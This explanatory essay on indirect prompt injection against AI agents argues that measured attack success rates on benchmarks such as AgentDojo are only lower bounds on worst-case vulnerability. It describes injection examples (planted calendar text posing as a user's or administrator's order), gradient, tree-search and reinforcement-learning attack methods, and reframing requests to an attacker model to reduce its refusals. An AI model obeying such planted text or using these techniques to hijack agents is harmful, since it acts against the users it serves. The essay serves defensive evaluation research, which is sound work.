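# Why attack success rates against prompt-injection defences are only lower bounds

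## Prompt injection, its defences and how attack success is measured

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on AI agents in which someone plants instructions in content that an agent will read while working for somebody else. An AI agent here is a large language model with tools, which are functions that let it search a calendar, open a web page, send an email or pay a bill. When the attack works, the agent uses its tools to do something the attacker wants and the user did not ask for. Developers have proposed many defences, and they usually evaluate a defence by running a set of attacks against it and reporting the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that succeed.

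### How planted text redirects an agent

An agent works in a loop. The model starts with the user's request and a system message that sets out its role and tools. It reasons about what to do and calls a tool, then the surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation. This repeats until the model gives a final answer. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, point out that the model receives all of this as one continuous sequence of tokens, or word fragments. Special markers show where the user's request ends and a tool's output begins, but nothing in the architecture separates the two, so the model processes a stranger's email through the same mechanism as the user's own words.

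The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls the attack "agent hijacking". CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) describes it as the latest example of an old security problem, in which systems do not clearly separate trusted instructions from untrusted data.

Developers train models to rank text by its marker, so that a user's message outranks a web page, which the model should use as information and never obey. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, give evidence that models identify the source of a text largely by how it sounds. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on identical text inside different markers, so that the probes could pick up only the effect of the marker. They then put a whole conversation, including a model's own reasoning, inside user markers.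 In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the probes still gave the passages that sounded like reasoning an average probability of 85% of being the model's reasoning and 2% of being user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, success rose from 2% among the attempts with the least measured confusion to 70% among those with the most, though this is only a correlation. In a more direct test on a related attack, they had another model rephrase the attacker's text to keep its argument but remove its imitated style, and success fell from 61% to 10%.

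Jailbreaking is a different attack, in which the user is the adversary and tries to get prohibited content out of a safety-trained model. In indirect prompt injection, the user is innocent and the adversary is a third party who can write to something the agent reads. Willison (2024) complained on his weblog that people keep calling jailbreaking "prompt injection".

### Families of defence

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) sorts existing defences into four groups, according to whether they change the prompt, screen the data, retrain the model or restrict the system around it. Other groupings are possible. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses three groups and divides the training methods between two of them.

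The easiest defences to deploy change only the wording of the prompt. An operator can wrap every tool output in delimiters and tell the model to ignore any instructions between them, a technique called spotlighting. The operator can also repeat the user's request after each tool output, so that the untrusted text sits between two copies of the request. Both defences depend on the model following the operator's wording.

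Filters check a tool's output before the model reads it. Some are small classifiers, trained on examples of injections, that stop the agent or drop the text when they detect one. Others use a second language model. For instance, the Sanitizer of Bhagwatkar and colleagues receives the user's task along with each tool output and removes whatever looks like an injection. Filters can miss injections, and they can also raise false alarms that leave the user's task unfinished.

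Developers can build a defence into the model itself by fine-tuning it to give higher-ranked messages priority or to ignore instructions that arrive as data. This takes considerable resources and access to the weights, so a company that rents a closed model mostly has to rely on the vendor's training. It is also unclear what the model learns. Ye and colleagues distinguish a model that recognises a web page as a web page from one that has memorised what common attacks look like. The two can behave identically on familiar attacks but differently on a new one.

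System-level defences limit what the agent can do, or where untrusted data can flow, rather than trying to recognise injections. A simple example is the tool filter, which has the model pick the tools it needs before it sees any untrusted data. An agent asked to summarise emails gets a tool for reading them but none for sending them. More elaborate designs, such as CaMeL, run the agent's actions through a custom interpreter that enforces security policies. These defences make agents less flexible. An agent cannot always tell in advance which tools it will need, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues note that CaMeL improves security but reduces the number of tasks completed.

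### How AgentDojo tests a defence

Researchers need a common set of tasks and attacks to compare defences, and many use *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built for this purpose. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) used it to compare 13 models from six providers.

AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each environment has a state, made up of invented emails, events, files or transactions, and tools that read or change it. A user task is an ordinary request. An attacker task (called an injection task in the paper) is something the attacker wants done, from sending a harmless email to passing on a security code. AgentDojo pairs every user task with every attacker task in the same environment, and each pair is a test case. The workspace had 40 user tasks and 6 attacker tasks,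 which made 240 test cases. Slack had 105, the travel agency 140 and the bank 144, for a total of 629.

Later papers often count 949 cases. The increase exactly matches the number of cases added by expanding the workspace's attacker tasks from 6 to 14, the number in the current version. Some of the new tasks, which involve stealing data in bulk, came from *agentdojo inspect*, CAISI's variant of the benchmark.

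The attacker can write only at injection points, which are placeholders that the designers put in the state wherever outsiders' text would naturally appear, such as the body of an email. Each user task also comes with a sequence of tool calls that solves it. The software uses that sequence to find the placeholders the agent will come across, so that the injection is not placed in a file the agent never opens.

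A fixed template usually fills the placeholder. It has a few lines of persuasion and a slot for the attacker task. Researchers can add other attacks by writing a function that takes an attacker task and returns a text for each placeholder.

When the agent has finished, two short programs check the outcome. One uses the agent's answer and the changes in the state to decide whether it completed the user task, and the other decides whether it completed the attacker task. Each returns yes or no. Debenedetti and colleagues preferred such programs to a language model judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge. The programs have faults too, and some are too strict.

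### One test case, from request to score

In one example from the workspace tasks in *AgentDojo*, as implemented in Inspect Evals, a public library of AI evaluations, the user asks for the names and email addresses of the other people invited to a networking event on May 26th. The attacker wants the agent to send a one-line greeting, with a given subject line, to an address the attacker chose. The email is harmless, but nobody with authority over the agent asked for it.

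The agent reads the request and searches the calendar. The tool returns the event, including the text that the attacker planted in it. In AgentDojo's standard template, this text is presented as an important message from the user, asking the agent to do something else first. Hofer and colleagues ran the same pair against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and one of their successful injections was written as an administrator's order to abandon the calendar lookup. A resistant agent treats the planted text as part of the calendar entry and answers with the addresses, while a hijacked agent follows it and calls the email tool.

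The program for the attacker task then checks whether the email is in the final state of the environment. If it is, the attack has succeeded, whatever the agent told the user. If the agent said it would send the email but got the tool call wrong, the attack has failed. The program for the user task separately checks the answer to the original question, so an agent can complete both tasks or neither.

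### Three rates and what each one counts

Suppose a small suite has 10 user tasks and 5 attacker tasks, and therefore 50 test cases.

Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when no injection is present. The agent completes 8 of the 10 user tasks on clean data, so its benign utility is 80%.

Utility under attack is the share of test cases in which the agent completes the user's task when an injection is present. If the agent completes the user's task in 35 of the 50 test cases, its utility under attack is 70%. Debenedetti and colleagues also require that the agent cause no adversarial side effects, but Bhagwatkar and colleagues don't include this condition in their definition.

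The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's task. If that happens in 1 case out of 50, the ASR is 2%.

The ASR means little without the other two measures, since an agent that refuses every request has an ASR of zero. In Bhagwatkar and colleagues' results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of 2024, a detector that screens tool outputs lowers the ASR from 57.7% to 8.0% but also lowers benign utility from 83% to 41%. A model can also have a low ASR because it is not very capable. Among the models that Debenedetti and colleagues tested in 2024, Command R+ had the lowest ASR, just under 1%, although it had no added defence and completed only a quarter of the user tasks on clean data. They suggest that weak models often fail at the attacker's task even when they try to follow the injected instructions. A defended agent's ASR therefore needs to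 be compared with an undefended baseline, the same agent on the same tasks and attacks with the defence removed.

### The attacker in the test

A static attack is an injection whose text the evaluator fixes before testing the defence and does not change in response to it. AgentDojo's templates are static attacks. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the injection in response to the defence, using knowledge of its design or feedback from failed attempts. Debenedetti and colleagues use the term "adaptive" for an attacker who tries several templates and keeps the best one for each test case. This is a weak form of adaptation because the feedback only selects among existing texts.

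The AgentDojo paper argues against keeping the benchmark static, because it is very easy to build a defence that stops any one particular attack. In practice, many evaluators run the attacks supplied with the benchmark. The Inspect Evals version includes only one, the standard template. According to its documentation, US and British government teams have developed better attacks that are not public.

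Attackers also differ in their access to the model. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would shift the output. An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Attackers normally have white-box access to open models, which anyone can download, while an outsider attacking a commercial model usually has black-box access.

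Access is one part of the threat model, the set of assumptions about what the attacker knows, controls and observes, and how much effort it may use. Two papers that report an ASR on AgentDojo tasks assume very different attackers, so their figures measure different things. The attacker in Hofer and colleagues' paper knows the whole design of the system, including its prompt templates and tool descriptions, and in some experiments the exact request the user will make. Ma and colleagues assume an attacker that knows neither the user's request nor which defence is running, if any. It can write to at least one place the agent will read and submit candidate texts a limited number of times, but it sees only when one succeeds.

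The measured attack success rate can vary widely even when the agent and the tasks stay the same. Debenedetti and colleagues tried four attack templates on GPT-4o without any added defence. The simplest, little more than a to-do note, succeeded in 3.7% of cases, and the strongest succeeded in 57.7% (47.7% elsewhere in the same paper). CAISI tested an agent running on the October 2024 upgrade of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the more resistant models of its day. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI's staff and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for that model, and the best of these succeeded 81% of the time on held-out user tasks.

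A reader who had seen only the 3.7% or the 11% could not have told from that number that a much higher one was within reach. Likewise, if a paper reports an ASR of 2% for a new defence, an attacker who was not in the test might succeed much more often.

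## Why a measured success rate bounds vulnerability from below

A successful attack proves that a defence can be bypassed, but a failed attack proves much less, because a different text might have worked. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes this asymmetry, in which an attacker has to demonstrate only one way past a defence, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. A measured success rate can therefore show that a defence is at least that vulnerable, but it can't rule out that the defence is more vulnerable.

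### The inequality

Let d be a defence, c a test case and x an injection. Let p(d, c, x) be the chance that the agent carries out the attacker's task in case c when it reads x with d running. This is a chance and not a plain yes or no because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same injection can work on one run and fail on the next. The threat model determines which injections the attacker may use. Call that set X. The worst-case success rate of d is then

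W(d) = the average over c of [ the maximum of p(d, c, x) over all x in X ].

A defence's vulnerability is the average, over the cases, of the chance that the best injection the threat model allows in each case would succeed, whether or not anyone has found it.

A test covers a smaller set of injections, T, all of which belong to X. In any given case, the best injection in T is also in X, so it cannot beat the best one in X. The same inequality holds for the average over the cases, so the rate for the tested injections is at most W(d). This is true however the model works and however the evaluator chose T, but it doesn't show how far below W(d) the measured rate lies.

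Evaluators cannot find the worst case by trying every attack, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 possible texts of 100 tokens. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) contrast finding the worst case with measuring average performance, for which a few hundred or a few thousand random samples are often enough. Such samples do not give the worst case, so evaluators have to approximate it by searching for strong attacks.

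Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, stated the same inequality for image classifiers. The average error on a held-out test set is an unbiased estimate of a model's expected error, but the error measured against one particular adversary is biased downwards from the true worst case. They call the difference the model's "obscurity" to that adversary. Obscurity is high when a model has many weaknesses that the adversary fails to find. A low measured rate can come from real robustness or from obscurity, and the rate alone doesn't distinguish them. (Papers on image classifiers usually report accuracy under attack, so the same inequality appears there as an upper bound on robustness.)

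### Ways of aggregating over attacks

Most evaluators run several attacks and must then combine the results into one number. An attack here is a rule that supplies a text for every test case, such as one of AgentDojo's templates. Suppose an evaluator runs three attacks on ten cases, and on any given case each attack either always works or never does.

| | Cases broken | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 1 | 10% |
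| Attack 2 | 2, 3 | 20% |
| Attack 3 | 3, 4, 5 | 30% |
| Mean over the three attacks | | 20% |
| Best single attack | 3, 4, 5 | 30% |
| At least one attack succeeds | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 50% |

The worst-case rate for this defence is between 50% and 100%. All three summary figures are lower bounds on it. The average attack's success rate is never higher than the best single attack's, which is never higher than the rate from choosing the best attack for each case. The worst-case rate is at least as high as that last figure because it also covers attacks nobody ran.

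The mean is the least useful of these figures, since an evaluator can lower it by adding weak attacks. If a fourth attack breaks only case 7, the mean falls from 20% to 17.5%, even though the evaluator has broken a case that the other attacks did not. The best single attack stays at 30%, and the share of cases broken by at least one attack rises to 60%.

Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, made this argument about papers on image classifiers, which often printed a long table of attacks and claimed that a defence was strong because it did well against most of them. An attacker will pick the attack that works, so a defence that fails against one allowed attack has failed. He also showed that the success rate of the best single attack can greatly understate vulnerability. If each of n attacks breaks a different one of n cases and no other, every attack has a success rate of 1/n,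 which approaches zero as n grows, yet an attacker who chooses the right attack for each case always succeeds. His remedy, which he calls attack bundling, is to take the maximum over attacks for each case before averaging across cases.

Carlini and colleagues recommend the same per-case figure, but note that for image classifiers the worst single attack often comes very close to it. The difference can matter more when people write the attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran a competition in which over 500 participants attacked defended language models. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human participants collectively succeeded 100% of the time. The human figure pools many people's attempts, so it doesn't measure how well any one of them would have done alone.

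### Why two lower bounds do not rank two defences

Suppose defence A has a measured attack success rate of 2% and defence B has one of 10%, on the same 50 cases and with the same attack. For worst-case rates, these results show only that A's is at least 2% and B's is at least 10%. Both would still be true if A's worst-case rate were 90% and B's were 15%, so the evaluator can't conclude that A is more secure in the worst case.

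Such a reversal can happen with ordinary defences. A might be a filter trained on familiar templates, and the test used a familiar template. B might be a tool filter that stops the agent from doing the attacker's task in most cases but has no effect in the rest. If the evaluator adds an attack that rewords its text until A passes it, and this attack succeeds in 30 of the 50 cases under A and 8 under B, the measured rates become at least 60% and at least 16%, and the ranking reverses.

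A stronger attack can reverse the ranking of two defences. Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, tested StruQ and SecAlign, which both fine-tune a model to ignore instructions placed in its data. They report each attack's average success score, from 0 to 1, because some of their tasks allow partial credit. A hand-written attack that combines several known tricks scored 0.03 against StruQ and 0.06 against SecAlign, so StruQ looked slightly better. GCG, an attack that uses the model's gradients to search for an effective string of tokens, scored 0.80 against StruQ and 0.24 against SecAlign. They ran GCG on only 50 pairs of tasks to save computing time, so the exact scores are rough, but the gap is too large to be explained by the small sample. A second benchmark showed the same reversal, with a smaller gap and only 25 pairs.

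The reversed ranking may also be wrong, since an even stronger attack might succeed more often against SecAlign than against StruQ. To show that one defence is better, an evaluator needs an upper bound on its worst-case rate that lies below the lower bound for the other. Attacks alone can supply this only when one defence reaches the maximum rate. When Jia and colleagues adapted GCG to the two defences, StruQ's score rose to 1.00 and SecAlign's to 0.46. No score can exceed 1.00, so on those 50 pairs SecAlign can at worst tie with StruQ. In other cases, the upper bound has to come from a guarantee about the system's design.

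Comparisons also go wrong when the two rates measure different things. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat each ASR as an estimate of an underlying quantity and ask whether those quantities are comparable. They discuss a jailbreaking paper that reported 89% for its own method and 31% for GCG. The paper generated 392 responses to each prompt for its own method and scored the most promising one, but generated only one response for GCG. Many attempts will usually beat one, even if the methods are equally good, so the comparison shows little about which attack is stronger. The same problem arises with two defences if one paper reports the success rate of the best single attack and the other reports the share of cases that any attack broke.

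### Sampling error and search error

A measured rate can differ from the worst-case rate for two reasons, which need different remedies: sampling error, from running a limited number of trials, and search error, from not having the best attacks. In Uesato and colleagues' terms, search error is the defence's obscurity to the attacks tested.

Suppose an evaluator has a pool of injections and test cases, draws 100 combinations at random and sees no successes. If the true success rate across the pool were q, the chance of 100 failures in a row would be (1 − q)^100. This chance drops to 5% when q is about 3%, which is therefore the 95% upper confidence limit for the pool. With 1,000 failures in a row, the limit would be about 0.3%.

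That limit applies only to the distribution of attacks that the evaluator sampled. If some phrasing outside that distribution works in every case, the worst-case rate is 100%, and drawing more attacks from the distribution would never reveal it. More trials reduce sampling error but not search error, which comes from missing stronger attacks. A confidence interval around an ASR covers only sampling error, so a weak test can produce a narrow interval and look precise.

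Random testing can easily miss rare failures, even when the pool contains them. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of catching the failure. An adversary who looks for it may find it much sooner.

Sampling error can push a measured rate up or down, while search error can only push it down. The inequality therefore holds for the true rates of the tested attacks, but only approximately for observed rates. An attack with a true rate of 10% has about a 7% chance of succeeding at least 3 times in 10 trials, and an evaluator who then reported "at least 30%" would be wrong.

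Search error is hard to measure directly because nobody knows the worst-case rate, but evaluators can measure how much a better search adds. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares AgentDojo's built-in static attacks with a set of adaptive attacks against the same defences on Qwen3-4B. Each defence's highest ASR averaged 21.7% under the static attacks and 41.8% under the adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, another small open model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Leaving noise aside, these gaps are lower bounds on the search error of the static tests, since the adaptive attacks were probably not the best possible either.

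The measured success rate against the same model can keep rising as the attacker puts in more effort. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model tested, succeeded 13% of the time when the attacker could make 150 queries and 34% at the full search budget. The 13% figure is a lower bound under a threat model where the attacker has 150 queries, and a looser one if the attacker has more.

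### When the bound fails

The inequality is arithmetic, but it holds for a published ASR only if the evaluator counted real successes by allowed attacks on the right cases. If any of these conditions fails, the published ASR may be higher than the worst-case rate.

Scoring errors matter most when the true rate is low. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for their effect. If attacks truly succeed at rate a, and the scorer recognises a share t of the successes and wrongly accepts a share f of the failures, then the expected measured rate is

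t × a + f × (1 − a).

Suppose the true success rate is 1%, and the scorer recognises every success but also counts 5% of failures as successes. The measured rate will be about 6%, and most of the reported successes will be false. Missed successes lower the measured rate, so it remains a valid but looser lower bound. Scoring errors can also make two equally vulnerable systems look different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, both systems have a true rate of 50% and the scorer is right 80% of the time on each, but it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, so the measured rates are 60% and 46%.

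To reduce this problem, Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand to make sure none exploited a flaw in the scoring. Jia and colleagues paired only tasks with different correct answers, so that a model couldn't appear hijacked just by doing the user's task.

A second problem is an attack that the threat model does not allow. If a defence claims to protect against outsiders who can write only to web pages, an attack that edits the system message does not test that claim. Carlini and colleagues say that such results can still be useful research, because they show the limits of what the defence offers, but that they do not count as breaking it. The attacker's access to the model matters in the same way. The GCG scores for StruQ and SecAlign are lower bounds for an attacker who has the model's weights, but an outsider with black-box access might do worse. A success rate measured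 with black-box access is also a lower bound for an attacker with the weights, who can do anything that an outsider can.

The per-case figure can violate the threat model less visibly, because it assumes that the attacker can choose a different injection for each case. Goodfellow points out that a real attacker may not know the starting input in advance, or may have no time to try many attacks on it. In Ma and colleagues' threat model, the attacker doesn't know the user's request, so it has to use the same text for every possible request. In the earlier example, the 50% figure requires switching injections between cases. For an attacker limited to one text across all ten cases, the valid lower bound is therefore the 30% achieved by the best single attack.

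An ASR is also an average over particular test cases, so a lower bound for one set is not necessarily a lower bound for another. The comparison of static and adaptive attacks on Qwen3-4B used 40 AgentDojo cases selected because they were vulnerable, since running every adaptive attack on the whole benchmark would have cost too much. That selection is reasonable for measuring how much adaptation adds, but the resulting rates don't apply to the full benchmark. If an attack succeeds on 20 of the 40 selected cases, its ASR on that subset is 50%, but those 20 successes guarantee an ASR of only about 3% on all 629 cases in the original benchmark.

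The last problem is that the highest of several noisy success rates can exceed the true worst-case rate. Suppose an evaluator tries twenty attacks once each on 40 cases, every attack has a true success rate of 10% in every case, and no allowed injection does better. Each attack should succeed about 4 times, but some will succeed more often by chance. If the trials are independent, the number of successes for each attack follows a binomial distribution, with a 95.8% chance of at most 7 successes. The chance that all twenty attacks get at most 7 is 0.958 to the twentieth power, or about 42%. So there is a 58% chance that at least one attack gets 8 or more successes, which is a measured rate of 20% or higher. The expected highest measured rate is 19.6%, nearly twice the true rate.

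This problem affects the per-case figure much more. The chance that at least one of the twenty attacks succeeds in a given case is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%, so an evaluator who counts a case as broken after a single success would report about 35 of the 40 cases as broken. The 88% figure correctly estimates what an attacker can do with twenty attempts, but it is not a valid lower bound on the success rate of a single attempt, because it is almost nine times that rate.

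The evaluator can correct for selection by repeating the winning attack on the same cases or trying it on new ones, and reporting only the new result. In the example, the expected rate would fall back to 10%. For the per-case figure, the evaluator would pick an injection for each case and then run it several more times. CAISI did something similar when it scored its best new attack on held-out user tasks. The highest rates in the 40-case comparison probably include some selection bias, because each is a maximum over several attacks on a small sample, but that bias would be unlikely to explain a gap of 20 points.

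### Vulnerability and how often attacks succeed in deployment

The worst-case rate describes what would happen if a capable attacker targeted every case. How often attacks succeed in deployment also depends on how many attackers there are, how good they are and what they target, so even a valid lower bound on the worst-case rate is not a lower bound on the success rate in deployment.

Suppose an agent reads a million web pages, of which 100 contain injections. Ninety of these are crude and succeed 1% of the time, and ten are as good as the best attack in the evaluator's test, which succeeded 30% of the time. The expected number of successes is 0.9 + 3, or about 4, which is roughly 4% of attempted attacks and 0.0004% of pages. Both figures are far below the 30% measured in the test, even though the agent is still vulnerable to attacks that succeed 30% of the time.

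The deployed system may also differ from the tested one. It might ask the user to confirm a payment, or its operator might ban accounts that seem to be trying out attacks. But attackers can concentrate on the cases where they do best, while an ASR weights every case equally. If most real attacks target the tenth of cases where the defence is weakest, they could succeed more often than the measured average. So the rate in deployment may be higher or lower than the measured ASR, and finding out which requires data on actual attacks.

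A low frequency in deployment is similarly poor evidence of a low worst-case rate. It might only mean that few capable people have tried.

### The precedent from image classifiers

Researchers had this problem with image classifiers before they had it with agents. An adversarial example is an image altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. Many papers proposed defences, which other researchers repeatedly got past with better attacks.

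Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference, all of which claimed to withstand attackers with white-box access. Seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, which deny the attacker a useful gradient to follow but don't remove the adversarial examples. New attacks got past six of the seven completely and one partially, within the threat model that each paper had set. Uesato and colleagues reported similar results around the same time, reducing one defence's accuracy from 75% under its original evaluation to zero. Both groups also tested a method that trains the classifier on adversarial examples generated afresh during training, and neither group invalidated its claims.

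In 2019, Carlini and colleagues published a long checklist for evaluating defences, with adaptive attacks near the top. They warned readers not to follow it mechanically, because a completely ineffective defence could probably satisfy every item.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences that developers had tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The researchers then got past all thirteen recent defences they examined. They had chosen these to illustrate different ideas, not at random, but they did not drop any that proved hard to break. Nearly all of the original papers had included an adaptive attack, but often the developers had reused one that beat an earlier defence without changing it to suit the new one. Tramèr and colleagues needed no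 new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers, though no single attack would have worked on all thirteen.

This history shows that a test can include an adaptive attack and still have a large search error. The problem may be worse for language models. Against image classifiers, gradient-based search takes little compute and is very effective once someone has set it up properly. Nasr and colleagues write that automated attacks on language models are slower and less reliable, and that expert humans routinely outperform them. If they are right, a failed automated search is weaker evidence for an agent's defence than for an image classifier's.

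## What makes an injection strong: search method, feedback and the attacker's knowledge

An attack is strong when its success rate is close to the worst-case rate. Nobody knows the worst-case rate, so readers have to judge an attack by the search that produced it. A search that is limited to one kind of text, or that makes little use of feedback from failed attempts, may miss injections that a better search would find.

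### The loop behind automated attacks

Most automated attacks repeat four steps. The attacker proposes candidate injections, runs the agent with each one in place, scores the results, and uses the scores to update how it proposes new candidates. The loop ends when an injection works or the search budget runs out. AgentDojo's templates count as static attacks because they are not updated in response to scores.

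Scoring is usually the hardest step. AgentDojo's checking program reports only success or failure, and against a good defence almost every early candidate fails. After 100 failures, an attacker with only this score can't tell which candidate to build on. Automated attacks therefore often add a substitute score that separates near misses from hopeless attempts, such as the probability that the model would agree to the attacker's task. The search can then make progress before its first success, but only if a better substitute score means the injection is closer to working.

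### Gradient search

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) needs white-box access. Its inventors built it for jailbreaking, and Hofer and colleagues adapted it to agents. They kept the attacker's instruction fixed and put 15 adjustable tokens before it and 15 after it. Their substitute score was the probability that the model would reply with a sentence agreeing to the attacker's task. At each step, the program uses the gradient to find token swaps that might raise this probability, tries 256 candidates, and starts the next step from the best one. An 800-step run tries 204,800 candidates. The result is a plain instruction surrounded by what looks like random text.

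Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) point out in *Learning to Inject* that this score measures agreement, while a successful attack needs the right tool call with the right arguments. Hofer and colleagues tried scoring the probability of the exact tool call instead, but that did worse, with about 5% success against 13% on a reduced set of cases. They blame the format of tool calls, which takes many tokens and breaks easily.

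The gradient is also a poor guide, because it describes the effect of a tiny change, and replacing one token with another is a much larger one. Hofer and colleagues ran a version of GCG that picked its swaps at random. It succeeded about 33% of the time on the Slack and workspace tasks, compared with about 25% for the version with gradients. The difference may be noise, but the gradients can't have helped much.

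Implementation details also affect how well an attack works. On the workspace tasks, the attack succeeded about 14% of the time with tokens on both sides of the instruction, 8% with all 30 in front and 3% with all 30 behind. If a paper reports only that "GCG failed", readers cannot tell how good the attack was.

### Tree search by a language model

TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) needs only black-box access. An attacker language model writes injections in ordinary prose. The target agent runs with each injection in place, and a judge model rates the agent's response from 1 to 10. The attacker model then receives the rating, the agent's reply and its tool calls, and writes several revisions. The search keeps only the most promising branches. Hofer and colleagues started from three injections, wrote three revisions of each surviving candidate, kept at most eight candidates per round and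 stopped after five rounds.

The search stops once the judge's rating is high enough, so a false positive can end it with an injection that doesn't work. Hofer and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with AgentDojo's checking programs for attacks on Qwen3-4B. The judge had recognised every real success, but only 52% of the attacks it accepted had actually worked. Its rating is based only on the agent's first response, and an agent that agrees to a task may still get the tool call wrong.

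The attacker model may also refuse to help. With GPT-5-mini as the attacker, about 47% of the search outcomes that Hofer and colleagues examined were empty or contained a refusal instead of an injection. Some attacker models wrote injections containing warnings to the target not to trust them. The researchers described the work to the attacker as a defensive security assessment and gave refusals low ratings, which reduced the share to about 23%. Without such measures, a low ASR may reflect the attacker model's safety training rather than the strength of the defence.

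Pruning can discard a branch that would have succeeded later. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper about retraining agents on successful injections, compared TAP with a genetic search, which keeps a varied set of candidates and rewrites one while drawing on others. Both used the same attacker and judge models and about 250 attempts per test case, so the comparison isolates the search method fairly well. With no added defence, TAP succeeded in 7.5% of 40 test cases on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compared with 17.5% for genetic search. The rates were 40% and 70% on Qwen3.6-27B, and 50% and 92.5% on gpt-oss-20b.

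### Reinforcement learning

TAP normally starts from scratch for each test case. Reinforcement learning instead changes the attacker model's weights, so the model gets better at writing injections and can often write them for new tasks without another search. Training takes a lot of computing power and many runs of the agent, but it doesn't need access to the agent's weights.

RL-Hammer, PISmith and AutoInject are three attackers trained with a method called GRPO. The attacker model writes a group of candidates for the same case, and each candidate gets a reward r, for instance 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. GRPO gives each candidate an advantage,

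A = (r − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation,

and makes candidates with a positive advantage more likely in future. If one candidate in a group of 16 succeeds, its advantage is about 3.9, and each failure has an advantage of about −0.26. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean and the attacker learns nothing.

A strong defence produces many groups of the second kind. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes a further problem. When successes are rare, the attacker model copies the first few it finds, its outputs become increasingly similar, and it stops exploring before it finds an approach that works widely.

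The three attackers deal with rare successes differently. RL-Hammer, as Yin and colleagues describe it, trains against an undefended model and a defended one together, so that some candidates succeed early. Chen and colleagues object that real attackers can rarely put a weaker model into the target's environment. PISmith adds a bonus for varied output while successes are rare and gives those successes extra weight. AutoInject, the attacker from *Learning to Inject*, uses another language model to judge whether a new candidate looks more promising than the best one so far. This lets it learn even when both have failed, although the judgement is a guess, like the ratings of TAP's judge.

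How an attacker handles rare successes can matter a lot. Yin and colleagues attacked Meta-SecAlign-8B, an open model fine-tuned to ignore injections, on 13 sets of question-answering and other text tasks. The average success rate per attempt was 5% for plain GRPO, 11% for TAP, 48% for RL-Hammer and 87% for PISmith. PISmith's rate fell to 9% without its bonus for variety and to 57% without its extra weight on successes. These tasks involved no tools, and a language model decided whether each attack had succeeded, so the rates don't carry over directly to agents. But testing this model only with TAP would have greatly underestimated its vulnerability.

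Results on AgentDojo tasks for GPT-5-nano, a small commercial model from OpenAI, show a similar spread. The benchmark's templates succeeded at most 2% of the time in both papers. AutoInject reached 11.5%, with up to 260 queries for each test case. PISmith reached 24% per attempt, and 52% after Yin and colleagues added training tasks from AgentDyn, a benchmark that extends AgentDojo. The higher rates show that the 2% reflected the weakness of the templates. They don't rank the two attackers, because AutoInject and PISmith had different training and knowledge, and PISmith trained on workspace tasks that also counted towards its score.

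### Human testers

Human attackers follow the same loop less formally. They need a running agent to attack, time, and a reason to try hard. They can read the agent's whole reply, form a theory about why an attempt failed and switch to a different approach, which an automated search may be unable to do. CAISI's strongest attacks came from people, and in Nasr and colleagues' competition, people's attacks beat an automated search.

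Human testing is hard to scale or repeat. A team can't write thousands of injections each time a developer changes the defence, and results depend on who takes part. If a few testers find nothing in an afternoon, they may have lacked time or experience.

### More access and a weaker attack

Hofer and colleagues compared GCG and TAP on 80 AgentDojo test cases, pairing five user tasks with four attacker tasks in each of the four environments. The targets were Qwen3-4B, Gemma3-4B and GPT-5, then a frontier model. For each method they tried single-task attacks, where the attacker knows the user's exact request, and universal attacks, where one piece of text has to work when wrapped around many different instructions. They searched for the universal attacks on 18 training cases from three environments, leaving out the fourth, the travel agency. They repeated every search four times and ran each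 resulting injection six times.

The comparison leaves out TAP on Gemma3-4B, for lack of compatible software. GPT-5's weights are secret, so the researchers could test GCG on it only by reusing injections found on the open models. The table gives the attack success rates for the other two models.

| Attack | Qwen3-4B, single-task | Qwen3-4B, universal | GPT-5, single-task | GPT-5, universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
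| GCG | 23.0% | 24.1% | under 1% (reused) | under 1% (reused) |
| TAP, GPT-5-mini as attacker | 36.6% | 10.7% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| TAP, GPT-5 as attacker | 44.6% | 45.2% | 4.5% | 4.7% |

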